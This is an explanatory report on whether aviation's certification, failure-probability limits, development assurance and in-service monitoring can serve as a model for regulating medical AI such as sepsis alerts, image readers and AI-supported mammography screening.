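# Aviation certification and in-service monitoring as a model for assuring medical AI

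## Autopilots, clinical decision support and the case for comparing them

In aviation certification, an authority approves an aircraft, including its autopilot, before it carries passengers. In-service monitoring follows approval. Airlines report faults and study the data their aircraft record, crews report mistakes in confidence, and investigators work out why accidents happened. Several researchers have proposed that regulators and hospitals assure medical artificial intelligence (AI) in much the same way. The main candidate is clinical decision support, software that gives a clinician information or advice about a particular patient. How well the approach transfers depends partly on how closely such software resembles an autopilot, and the two are less alike than they first appear.

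### What an autopilot does

An autopilot steers an aircraft along a path that the crew has selected. *AC 25.1329-1C* (2014), the US Federal Aviation Administration's advice to manufacturers of large aircraft, treats the autopilot as part of a flight guidance system. That system also includes automatic thrust control and the flight director, a display that shows the pilot which way to steer. A separate flight management computer generates the route and speed profile, and the flight guidance system carries them out.

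A simple turn shows how little the machine decides. Suppose the pilot wants to fly due west. The pilot sets 270 degrees on a knob and engages the heading mode. The computer reads the current heading and bank angle, works out the direction and size of the turn, and picks a bank angle, usually 30 degrees or less. It then sends electrical commands to the servos, the motors that move the control surfaces. In the FAA's *Automated Flight Control*, a handbook chapter written mostly for pilots of light aircraft, the agency adds that an autopilot in this mode will hold the heading "until fuel starvation", whatever route the pilot has programmed elsewhere. If the pilot commands a climb steeper than the engine can sustain, the same equipment will fly the aircraft into a stall, where the wings no longer produce enough lift. (The rules for airliners are stricter here. They require some means of stopping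 the system from steering towards an unsafe speed.)

People remain responsible for everything else. In *Flightpath Management* (2022), its guidance to airlines, the FAA says that the pilot flying is "always controlling the airplane whether autoflight systems are on or off" and that the other pilot should be ready to intervene. It also advises airlines against policies that deal only with the use of automation, because these can shift responsibility for the flight path from the pilots to the equipment.

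### What clinical decision support does

Clinical decision support covers a much wider range of software. A sepsis alert runs in the background of a hospital's electronic records and estimates patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection in which delay is dangerous. It combines vital signs, laboratory results and other entries, and notifies a nurse or doctor when the estimated risk crosses a threshold. An image reader marks what looks abnormal in a scan or photograph, such as the pictures from a camera capsule that the patient has swallowed. A language-model assistant, which uses the same technology as ChatGPT, can summarise a patient's record, suggest diagnoses or answer a question about a drug. Its users can type almost anything, so its developer cannot list the inputs in advance.

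None of these programs treats the patient, so they are closer to a flight director than to an autopilot. With the autopilot off, the flight director displays cues that the pilot can follow by hand. The FAA lists "blindly following" those cues among pilots' common errors and tells pilots to compare them with the other instruments. The same concern in medicine is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation even when other evidence shows that it is wrong.

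The two kinds of software are also built differently. Engineers write the control laws of a conventional autopilot, whereas image readers, language models and many sepsis alerts learn their behaviour from data, often the records of past patients. These systems may do badly on patients who differ from those in the data.

### Two approvals, from first application to recall

The FAA approves aircraft in the United States, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) approves them for the European Union. The two agencies keep their requirements close. For example, when EASA proposed revising its autopilot specification, it wrote the new version to correspond to the FAA's rule of the same number.

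An autopilot normally enters service as part of an aircraft. The manufacturer applies for a type certificate, which is the authority's approval of the design, and every aircraft built under the certificate must match that design. Early on, the manufacturer and the FAA agree a certification plan for showing compliance through some mix of analysis, laboratory tests, simulator sessions and test flights. The FAA's published advice describes one acceptable way to comply, and an applicant may propose another. Once the certificate is issued, the factory can build copies, and an airline flies them under its own operating approval. The authority also oversees the airline's crews and maintenance programme.

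Faults then begin to appear in daily service. If the FAA finds an unsafe condition in one aircraft and judges that others of the same design are likely to have or develop it, the agency issues an airworthiness directive, a legally binding order to inspect, repair, modify or restrict every affected aircraft. An airline may not fly an aircraft that does not comply with the directive.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the FAA's medical counterpart in the United States, sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Many devices in the middle class, class II, reach the market by clearance, which requires the company to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. The first product of a new kind has no such equivalent, so the FDA must classify it before others can follow. The FDA did this for software that analyses capsule-camera images, first putting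 it in class II in December 2023 and then writing the classification into the federal regulations on 30 November 2026, according to The Priority Review's *FDA actions, week of November 30, 2026* (2026). The order attaches "special controls", requirements specific to that type of device, to address risks such as algorithm failure and false positives.

After clearance, a hospital buys the software, connects it to its own equipment and records, and decides which staff see the output and when. The FDA does not approve those choices. The manufacturer must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, and hospitals have reporting duties of their own. When a device proves defective, the usual remedy is a recall, which for software often means correcting it on site rather than removing it. In aviation, the authority issues airworthiness directives, whereas manufacturers start most device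 recalls themselves, and the FDA grades their seriousness and supervises them. The FDA can order a recall but seldom does.

In the United Kingdom, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) oversees medical devices, but independent "approved bodies" assess most products above the lowest risk class. US and UK regulators are both looking for rules better suited to generative AI, which produces text or images, and discussed their efforts at a conference in Boston, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.

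### Decision support that is not a device

An airliner's autopilot cannot avoid certification. A good deal of decision support can avoid device review, and does so lawfully. In 2016 the US Congress removed some of it from the legal definition of a medical device, an exclusion that the agency interprets in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a law firm's summary of that guidance, sets out the four conditions that software must meet to escape:

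1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test, or a pattern or signal from a device that records them.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, about the patient or more generally.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets that professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

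Software that reads medical images fails the first condition and is therefore a device. Among the FDA's examples of device software, Cooley also lists programs whose recommendations need an immediate response, for instance within 24 hours. A sepsis alert is meant to bring somebody to the bedside quickly, so it is a device too. Software that estimates the risk of a heart attack or stroke from test results, lifestyle and demographic information may go unreviewed. According to AGG's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator*, another law firm's account, the FDA also now intends not to enforce the device rules for software that offers a single recommendation, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

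Language-model assistants are harder to place, and the FDA is still deciding what to do with those that count as devices. In August the FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper asking how it should assess their risks, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards. The paper's framework has two axes: how independently a device acts, and how consequential an incorrect output would be. A business lobby welcomed that structure but asked for refinements in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). By early November the agency had received hundreds of comments, according to Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

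Hospitals also build their own models, which further complicates the comparison because airlines do not build their own autopilots. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, wants Congress to write a separate framework for models that academic medical centres develop and use. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* summarises his view that such models should be neither regulated as commercial devices nor left unregulated.

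Aviation research has already had a small influence on these boundaries. The FDA's guidance raises automation bias under the fourth condition and cites as evidence only a 2004 article from the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics. Cooley calls the point controversial because doctors make urgent decisions all the time and the article predates the smartphone era.

### The proposal to copy aviation

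Medicine has borrowed from aviation before. According to the history *The Moment of Patient Safety*, flying had become a key point of comparison for the British health service by around 2000, and confidential reporting, pre-flight checklists and simulator training were inspiring hospital versions. The newer proposal is to apply aviation's methods to medical software.

*Taking Off with AI*, by Bondi-Kelly, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2023), is the fullest early statement of the case for this comparison. The project began in early 2023, when two professors at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the machine-learning researcher Marzyeh Ghassemi and the aeronautics researcher Julie Shah, discussed how to keep biased models from harming marginalised patients. They recruited engineers, lawyers and policy analysts, as Ouyang recounts in *Stratospheric safety standards*. Lindsay Sanneman, a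 member of the group, compared health AI with the aviation of a century ago. The United States had 51 fatal air accidents in 1929, and the same rate at today's volume of flying would mean about 7,000 a year.

Bondi-Kelly and colleagues draw three lessons:

- Regulators should build feedback loops, so that mistakes lead to better rules and practice. The group's suggestions include a Health AI Safety Board to investigate failures.
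- Health care needs a culture of safety and openness, in which people have incentives to report failures and to communicate across the system.
- Experts who work with health AI should train extensively, retrain and earn accreditation, partly as a defence against automation bias.

The paper ends with problems on which aviation offers less guidance. Ouyang reports that it names existing US bodies that could act without waiting for a new regulator, among them the FDA, the Federal Trade Commission and the agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid. It also suggests that insurers could reward hospitals for good performance, with extra oversight to keep the scheme fair. Its outlook on timing is cautious, because Congress took decades to create the US system in which one body investigates accidents and another enforces the rules.

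*Flight rules for clinical AI* (Ong, Merle and colleagues, 2026) puts more weight on the person using the software. The team comes from eye hospitals and university departments in Britain, Germany and Austria, and from Lufthansa's flight safety department. They want medicine to treat AI as a "digital copilot" that supports human input rather than an autopilot that replaces it. They argue that few medical algorithms work alone in practice, and that "autonomous" and "decision support" are points on a continuum. They favour combining a high level of automation with a high level of clinician agency, meaning room to exercise judgement, because heavy automation without that agency produces complacency.

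As the FAA describes it, an autopilot never replaced the pilot's responsibility, and a human copilot is a qualified person who can take over the aircraft. Ong and colleagues don't give software a copilot's standing. The clinician remains "pilot-in-command", accountable for the overall judgement, though they add that developers, safety engineers and hospitals must share in keeping the system safe. Most of their recommendations concern training and practice without AI, but one, on approval, is that authorities should look beyond certifying the device and consider how to regulate the clinician and the software as a pair. They describe all of this as a source of transferable principles, "not intended as a blueprint".

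The two papers differ in emphasis but use the same reasoning. The case for adopting aviation's system depends on all four of its premises.

1. Airline flying became very safe. Ouyang cites an airline industry figure from 2022 which implies that somebody taking one flight every day would wait, on average, about 25,000 years for a fatal accident. Ong and colleagues cite research finding that passenger death rates have halved every decade.
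2. Certification, monitoring, reporting and investigation helped cause that improvement. Engines, navigation and weather forecasting got better over the same period, so the premise requires that these practices did a real share of the work.
3. The same practices can work on learned software used on patients. They grew up around equipment whose behaviour engineers specify, on aircraft built to a common design. Patients vary, and a model's accuracy can change when the patients or the data do.
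4. Health care has the conditions these practices need, or can build them. Ong and colleagues describe aviation's governance as central and well resourced, and health care's as possibly more fragmented or less well funded. People must also be willing to report what went wrong, and Ouyang notes that clinicians often fear punishment if they do.

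## Acceptable risk in aircraft and in medicine

Before an authority can approve an autopilot, it has to decide how often the equipment may go wrong. For large aircraft in the United States, the regulation 14 CFR 25.1309 sets this limit for almost every system on board. The worse the effect of a failure, the rarer that failure must be.

### Severity and probability

The regulation applies to failure conditions, which are the effects of one or more faults on the aircraft and the people in it. Different faults can therefore lead to the same failure condition. The manufacturer grades each condition by severity and then shows that it is rare enough. The regulation describes rarity in words such as "extremely remote", and the FAA's accompanying advice, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), gives the numbers.

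| Severity | Typical effect | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort for passengers | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | A crew too overloaded to rely on, or serious or fatal injury to a few other people | About 1 in 10 million |
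| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

These figures are averages. The manufacturer predicts how many times the condition will occur over the lives of all aircraft of the type, then divides by the total hours they will fly.

An autopilot failure can appear in several rows of the table. If the autopilot pushes the nose down at cruising altitude, the crew has time to disconnect it, but the same movement just above the runway could kill everyone on board. The FAA therefore tells manufacturers to consider the phase of flight when they grade a failure.

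Besides passing the numerical test, aircraft designs must follow the fail-safe principle. Designers must assume that any single part will fail on any flight, however reliable it is, and ensure that the failure is not catastrophic. The FAA makes narrow exceptions, for example for failures that any experienced engineer would dismiss as physically implausible. Designers usually need to combine several defences, such as backup systems, physical separation, warnings to the crew and regular checks.

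The regulation took its present form in the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), which took effect that September. The older text, which LegalFix's *§ 25.1309* reproduces, had only two grades of probability, "improbable" and "extremely improbable". The new rule adds a separate hazardous class, but it mainly addresses latent failures, which nobody notices when they happen. The FAA acknowledged that its previous rules did not stop it from approving an aircraft in which a latent failure and one further failure could cause a catastrophe. It also said that weak standards for latent failures had contributed to accidents and incidents.

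Manufacturers must now eliminate significant hidden faults where that is practical, and otherwise shorten the time they can go unnoticed. The rule is stricter where two failures are enough to cause a catastrophe and one of them can stay hidden for more than one flight. The probability that the hidden fault is present may not exceed 1 in 1,000, and the risk of catastrophe with that fault present may not exceed about 1 in 100,000 per flight hour. EASA had adopted similar criteria in January 2020.

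### Where one in a billion comes from

The catastrophic limit dates from the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. The FAA recounts how the British aviation authority arrived at it:

1. Severe accidents were happening about once in every million flight hours.
2. The authority roughly estimated that the design of aircraft systems caused 10% of them. That share came to one accident in 10 million hours, and the authority wanted Concorde to do better.
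3. Adding up the risk from every possible hazard proved impractical. The authority therefore assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and divided the allowance equally among them.

The sum is 10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion per flight hour for each condition.

Every input is a round number, and the last was chosen mainly for convenience. An aircraft with 500 catastrophic failure conditions, each at the limit, would have five times the allowed risk. The FAA has still kept the value because aircraft designed to it have proved acceptably safe in service. It does not treat the figure as a target for accident rates, and it won't accept a calculated probability of one in a billion if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

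The limit is less strict than it sounds. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculate in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that, if a particular failure occurs at this rate, the chance that it affects at least one of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years is about one in ten. Each aircraft has many critical systems, so the chance that at least one of them fails somewhere in the fleet is higher.

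### A fault tree for an autopilot

A fault tree starts with the outcome that engineers want to avoid and works down to the faults that could cause it. Engineers multiply the probabilities of two independent faults if both must occur together, and add them if either is enough, though the sum may be only approximate.

Suppose that an autopilot has one computer that steers and another, the monitor, that disconnects the autopilot if it detects a wrong command. The outcome to avoid is a violent nose-down movement just before landing. In this example, with invented numbers, the steering computer issues such a command once in 100,000 hours, and the monitor breaks down equally often. A wrong command takes effect only if both fail. On a one-hour flight that starts with a working monitor, the probability that both fail is 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰, a tenth of the limit.

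Now suppose mechanics test the monitor only once every 1,000 hours. A broken monitor makes no difference until the crew needs it, so it can stay broken for many flights. Shortly before the test, the chance that it has failed is about 1 in 100. The combined probability is then 1 in 10 million, a hundred times too high.

Sharing a part does more damage. Say that both computers take the aircraft's pitch angle from one sensor, which gives a false reading once in a million hours. The steering computer acts on the false reading. The monitor checks the command against the same reading and finds nothing wrong. The total is now 10⁻⁶ + 10⁻¹⁰, a thousand times the limit, and the second computer has contributed almost nothing. (A flight-control function on the Boeing 737 MAX relied on a single sensor in this way.)

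Engineers call this a common cause. The FAA's examples include a lost power supply, leaking fluid, a sensor that feeds several systems, and mistakes in design or maintenance. The agency counts any group of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. The shared-sensor design would therefore be unacceptable even if the sensor were a thousand times more reliable. A low combined probability also doesn't make a design acceptable if one of the faults is too likely. In the FAA's worked example, a pair of faults with a combined probability of one in a billion per flight is still unacceptable, because the hidden fault is present more than 1 time in 1,000.

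Giving each computer its own sensor fixes the invented autopilot's hardware, but if both computers run the same program, a mistake in it will make both go wrong on the same input. To complete the tree, engineers would need to know the probability of such a mistake.

### Why testing cannot demonstrate the target

The direct way to show that software meets a failure-rate limit is to run it and count the failures. If failures occur at a constant rate r, the probability of seeing none in T hours is e^(−rT). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below r, engineers need a failure-free test long enough that software with rate r would pass only 5% of the time. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, T must be about 3/r, which statisticians call the rule of three. For a rate of one failure per billion hours, the test must run for 3 billion hours without a failure. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000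 hours a year, would need 1,000 years to complete it.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993), a study for NASA, examined the obvious ways around this problem and found that none worked. One was to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli took a real program whose failure rate had fallen steeply over its first few repairs and generously assumed that the trend would continue. The program would reach the required level after 23 repairs, but the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years to appear.

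Engineers can also have separate teams write the same program and let the versions vote, in the hope that their failure probabilities multiply as hardware's do. In an experiment by the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions processed a million inputs, and they failed together much more often than independent programs would. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails on an input, the others are more likely to fail on it too. Testing may not expose this dependence. Butler and Finelli describe versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million. A century of testing would probably reveal no joint failure, and engineers might conclude that the versions were independent.

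Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion in a different way. An observer who starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it only an even chance of lasting another 1,000. Any greater confidence has to come from something other than the test. Mathematical proof can provide some of it, but a proof applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong.

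One dissenting paper from a British defence laboratory, *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014), argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case. Where they can, Ashmore wrote, merely following a standard may mean missing opportunities to reduce risk. But Ashmore thought quantification was unlikely to be practical in every case.

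Regulators have long certified aircraft despite this gap. *Design for Validation* reports that British officials certified the Airbus A320, an early airliner that depended on computers to fly, although their head of avionics admitted that they could not fully verify its software. When Littlewood and Strigini wrote, the one-in-a-billion requirement formally excluded software faults. Engineers can estimate how often hardware will fail from the records of individual parts. For complex software, the FAA instead accepts evidence of careful development, and it requires more rigour when a failure would be more severe.

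Medical software can avoid some of this testing time. Butler and Finelli found that testing becomes feasible when a program handles few inputs and engineers can replay them quickly. At ten inputs a second, their ultra-reliable system needs over a million years of testing. At one input a day, with each test taking a tenth of a second, it needs about 16 months. Image-reading software processes one examination at a time, and its developer can test it on an archive of old scans. But the developer needs a correct reading for every scan and an archive that resembles the patients on whom the software will be used.

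### A sepsis alert that works as designed

Decision support makes mistakes often enough for ordinary testing to measure them. For example, a hypothetical sepsis alert is used in a hospital with 10,000 admissions, 5% of which involve sepsis. Its sensitivity is 80%, meaning that it fires for 80% of the patients with sepsis. Its specificity is 90%, meaning that it stays silent for 90% of the others.

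| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| No sepsis | 950 | 8,550 | 9,500 |

The alert misses 100 cases and raises 950 false alarms, which make up about seven in ten of its alerts. Lowering the threshold would catch more of the missed cases but raise more false alarms, and an alert that fired for every patient would be useless even though it missed no one.

The FAA classes a failure that could kill one passenger as hazardous and limits its probability to about 1 in 10 million per flight hour. This alert misses a patient with a deadly illness in 1 of every 100 admissions. The units differ, and a missed alert does not necessarily lead to a death, because nurses and doctors are still looking after the patient. Still, the gap is so large that applying aviation's limits to every wrong answer would rule out almost all decision support.

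It would also misapply them. The FAA defines a failure as an occurrence after which a part no longer functions as intended, and reserves "error" for mistakes by people, such as pilots, mechanics or designers. The 100 missed patients need not involve either. Early sepsis resembles other illnesses and the alert predicts from incomplete information, so it will miss some patients and raise some false alarms even when it is working normally and its developers have done good work.

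The same alert can also have faults in the FAA's sense, such as a broken connection to the laboratory or an upgrade that changes the units of a blood test. Aviation's methods suit these problems well. A broken connection is a latent failure, because staff see no alerts, just as they would on a ward without sepsis. Under aviation's approach, the software would check that results are still arriving, warn staff when they stop, and limit how long a break can last unnoticed. A hospital could reasonably set a numerical limit on that time, whatever it decides about the alert's sensitivity.

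Aircraft warnings are imperfect too. The FAA's advice summarises the possible failures of equipment that predicts windshear (a sudden change in the wind that is dangerous near the ground) as false alerts, misleading information and loss of the ability to predict. Manufacturers must also assess nuisance alerts. So faults and wrong predictions are not always clearly distinct in aircraft, but wrong predictions are a far larger part of the problem in medicine.

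Redundancy is also harder to count on in medicine. How well a doctor backs up a sepsis alert depends on whether they both miss the same patients. Suppose that doctors working alone would also miss 20% of sepsis cases. If their misses were independent of the alert's, both would miss only 4%, or 20 of the 500 patients. If the same unusual patients defeated both, they would both miss 100. Littlewood and Strigini's point about difficult inputs suggests that the real number is somewhere in between. Doctors may also trust the alert and look less carefully when it doesn't fire. A hospital can only find out how many cases both miss by measuring the doctor and the software together.

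### Comparing a tool with current care

The main objection to setting any absolute target is that patients are already at risk before the software arrives. If staff would miss 150 cases without an alert, an alert that cuts that number to 100 may be well worth its false alarms. Littlewood and Strigini accepted this reasoning for robotic surgery in 1993. They wrote that because human surgeons fail fairly often, a moderately dependable robot would often reduce the risk.

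Aviation's history supports the objection, because its well-known absolute number came from a comparison with the practice of the time. The British authority began with the accident rate of its day, and the FAA first assigned probabilities so that adding more critical systems would not make catastrophic accidents more likely.

Aviation added a fixed limit on the probability of each failure condition. A manufacturer cannot excuse a dangerous autopilot with the lives saved by better brakes. Comparing average outcomes allows this trade, so a tool that helps most patients can look good even if it harms a few in a new way. The objection therefore holds for wrong predictions, where no limit near aviation's is achievable, but is much weaker for faults that developers can prevent.

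The best example of a comparison is a Swedish trial of AI in breast screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported its final results. The researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two groups. In the standard-care group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, software scored each mammogram for risk, used the score to send it to one radiologist or two, and marked suspicious areas.

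The main outcome was interval cancer, meaning cancer that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.65 to 1.18, so the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The researchers had decided beforehand to call the AI method "non-inferior" if they ruled out an increase of more than 20%. They narrowly did so, but they did not show that AI reduced interval cancers.

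Other results were more clearly favourable. Sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women rather than 5.0. Some cancers would never have caused harm, so finding more is not always better. But most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, which an expert panel took as a sign of real benefit in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

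Screening with AI still missed about a fifth of cancers, the same proportion as the hypothetical sepsis alert. Both AI screening and standard care would have failed an absolute standard borrowed from aircraft. Random assignment made the two groups of women similar, and both were screened in the same years, so the software and the new way of working probably caused the difference in sensitivity. The trial also measured the combined performance of radiologists and software, so its result doesn't depend on an assumption about whether they miss the same cancers.

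The losses allowed by a 20% margin can compound if regulators compare each new product with the previous one. After three successive products, each with 20% more interval cancers than the last, patients would have 73% more interval cancers than at the start. Comparing every new product with the original standard of care would prevent this.

The trial provides much less information about rare harms. Roughly 53,000 women were in the AI group. If none of them had suffered a particular serious harm, the rule of three would put the upper limit on its rate at about 1 in 18,000. This limit assumes that the researchers were looking for the harm and that it occurs independently in each woman. A faulty software update could affect everyone screened at a clinic that week, just as one bad sensor can cause errors in two computers, and a trial without such an update provides almost no evidence about that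 danger.

It can't guarantee the same performance elsewhere, either. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, calls the bar for starting "rather low", since in principle a clinic only has to connect the software to its existing systems. A British evaluation of Google's mammography software, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, required more than that. The software had done well on 115,973 past mammograms, but when the researchers ran it at 12 working sites, without letting it affect care, they had to recalibrate its threshold because the data had shifted.

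## Approving software by how it was built

Testing cannot show that a program fails less than once in a billion hours, so aviation authorities approve complex software mainly on evidence of how its developers specified, wrote and checked it. Engineers call this development assurance. The method assumes that people wrote the program and can explain what each part is for, which is not true of software that learns from data.

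### Assurance levels

Unlike a hydraulic pump, software doesn't wear out. It fails whenever conditions trigger a mistake in the program, and its developers don't know how many mistakes remain or how often flights will trigger them. They therefore give the software a level from A to E, based on the worst failure condition it could contribute to. The level determines how much work they must do under DO-178C, the main standard, which both the FAA and EASA accept.

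| Worst effect | Level | Objectives in DO-178C | Objectives needing an independent check | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | 71 | 30 | Every condition within every decision |
| Hazardous | B | 69 | 18 | Both outcomes of every decision |
| Major | C | 62 | 5 | Every statement in the code |
| Minor | D | 26 | 2 | No set amount of code |
| No safety effect | E | 0 | 0 | No set amount of code |

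An objective is a result the developers must achieve and document, such as requirements that don't contradict each other. An independent check is one done by someone other than the author.

DO-178C does not assign a failure rate to any level. Regulators assume that more thorough work leaves fewer dangerous mistakes. This assumption is plausible and consistent with airliners' safety record, but researchers have not established how much more reliable a program becomes when developers work to level A rather than level C.

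### From hazard to code

ARP4754B, a guideline from the engineering society SAE International, covers the aircraft and its systems. DO-178C takes over once engineers have decided what the software must do. The monitor in the earlier fault-tree example, which disconnects the autopilot if the steering computer issues a dangerous command, would go through roughly these steps:

1. **Hazard assessment.** Engineers list the system's functions and ask what would happen if each one stopped or misbehaved in each phase of flight. A violent nose-down movement just above the runway is catastrophic.
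2. **Level.** A catastrophic effect calls for level A. ARP4754B lets designers divide the burden between independent parts, so the steering computer and the monitor could both be level B, or one could be A and the other C. The designers must show that the same mistake is unlikely to get into both.
3. **Requirements.** The team turns what the system must do into software requirements, and then into more detailed ones that a programmer can code directly. Each piece of code must trace up to a requirement, and each requirement down to code and tests.
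4. **Reviews.** Reviewers check that the requirements are accurate, consistent and testable, and that the code does what they specify.
5. **Tests.** Testers work from the requirements rather than from the code, and include abnormal inputs.
6. **Structural coverage.** A tool records which parts of the program those tests exercised.

Test coverage requirements get stricter as the level rises. Suppose the monitor must disconnect the autopilot if the pilot presses the release button, or if the commanded pitch exceeds a limit while the aircraft is below 500 feet. At level C, one test in which the monitor disconnects may be enough to run every statement. Level B needs a second test in which it stays connected. Code that mistakenly has "or" instead of "and" between the pitch and height conditions could still pass both. Level A requires tests showing that each of the three conditions can change the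 outcome while the others stay fixed. That takes at least four tests, and one of them would expose the mistake.

Coverage is mainly a check on the tests. If the tests never run some of the code, a test or a requirement may be missing, or the code may do something nobody asked for. Coverage can't reveal a wrong requirement. If the height should have been 1,000 feet, the team can still build and verify software that uses the wrong figure. ARP4754B recommends that engineers confirm that requirements are correct and complete, but this relies heavily on their judgement.

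### Who makes the findings

A manufacturer must show that its design meets the rules, explain how, and certify that it has complied, as the FAA's *N 8110.118* (2023) sets out. Someone acting for the government must then judge whether the evidence is good enough. The FAA does not have the staff to examine everything, and US law lets it delegate many of these judgments to private individuals and companies.

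Some delegates are designated engineering representatives, specialists who work as consultants or on a manufacturer's staff. Large manufacturers usually hold an organization designation authorization, which lets a unit of their own employees make findings for the FAA. The FAA or its delegates typically carry out four reviews of a software project, covering the plans, development, verification and final package. The FAA can choose to make any finding itself, and is more likely to do so when the technology is new or a failure would be severe.

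Delegates are in an awkward position because the manufacturer pays them, but their judgement is supposed to serve the public. The FAA relied heavily on Boeing's own staff when it approved the 737 MAX. Congress later made it illegal to interfere with such employees' work for the agency and gave the FAA a say in who does that work.

Delegated work is easier to supervise when everyone agrees what a finding means. An engineer who certifies that tests covered every decision in a program applies a settled definition of test coverage, and someone at the FAA can repeat the check. There is no equivalent definition for neural networks yet.

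### Where a neural network breaks the method

A neural network calculates its output by multiplying its inputs by numbers called weights, adding the results, and repeating this through many layers. A training program, rather than a person, sets the weights, often millions of them, by adjusting them until the outputs match a set of examples. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers at Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, discuss the resulting difficulties in their paper *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*.

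Tracing is the first step to fail for neural networks. A reviewer can trace the number 500 in the monitor's code to the requirement it came from, but no requirement explains why one weight in a runway-detecting network is 0.37. The training examples collectively produced that value, and it has no meaning apart from the other weights. Examples also replace part of the written specification. A team can require the network to find runways in rain, but nobody can write down, pixel by pixel, what a runway in rain looks like.

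Structural coverage also stops being informative. The code that runs a network is mostly a short loop of multiplication and addition. Every input passes through all of it, so a single test case can achieve 100% coverage, as Bezzecchi and colleagues point out. A network with random weights would score as well as a trained one because both run the same code.

Even a good neural network can change slightly when engineers convert it to run on an aircraft's computers, which are less powerful than the ones used to train it. In SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), a joint committee of SAE and EUROCAE, a European standards body for aviation electronics, compared machine learning with the existing standards and concluded that those standards were not sufficient on their own.

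### Learning assurance

EASA's answer is learning assurance, which extends development assurance to a model's data, training and testing. Under EASA's definition, developers must find and correct errors in the learning process until they are adequately confident that the model meets its requirements at a stated level of performance, generalises (works on inputs it has not seen before) and is robust (keeps performing well when inputs change slightly).

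Engineers often draw conventional development as a V. The left arm descends from the aircraft's requirements to the code, and the right arm climbs back up through tests at each stage. EASA adds a second V for learning, which makes a W. For the runway detector, the added work might go like this:

1. The team defines the conditions of use, such as the airports, weather, light and camera angles.
2. It derives requirements for the data. If the aircraft will land at dusk in rain, the images must include dusk and rain, with correct labels.
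3. It splits the images into separate sets for training, tuning and final testing.
4. It trains the model and records the data and settings behind each version, so that investigators can trace a later error to its source.
5. It measures performance on images the model has never seen, and estimates how much worse the model might do in service.
6. It converts the model for the aircraft's computer and shows that the conversion has not degraded it.

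This lets an engineer trace requirements again, but only to a body of data and a version of the model, not to a particular weight. The fifth step is the hardest. EASA wants a quantified limit on how far performance can fall on new inputs. Mathematical guarantees for large networks are often too weak to be useful, so EASA has funded research into practical ways of producing such a limit.

The software used to train a model raises a further problem because it takes over much of the design. According to *Securing Artificial Intelligence Machine Learning Aviation*, from AIA, the US aerospace manufacturers' association, aviation normally requires developers to qualify a tool that takes over a step of the process, to give assurance that it works as well as a person would. EASA would rather not rely on the training software, and concentrates on the fixed model it produces.

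EASA is now turning its guidance into rules. In November 2025 it published NPA 2025-07, a proposed set of specifications for trustworthy AI that also responds to the EU's AI Act. The proposal allows for "controlled experimentation with AI in lower-risk areas", according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025). Public comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not responded to them by September, according to Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026). A second proposal is due to apply the general rules to particular parts of aviation.

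EASA (2026) released the proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper in June. The previous issue covered machine learning that assists people or works alongside them. The new one adds reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from rewards, and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit rules. It also covers "advanced automation", where the human user may be remote or absent. The concept paper is guidance and does not approve any software.

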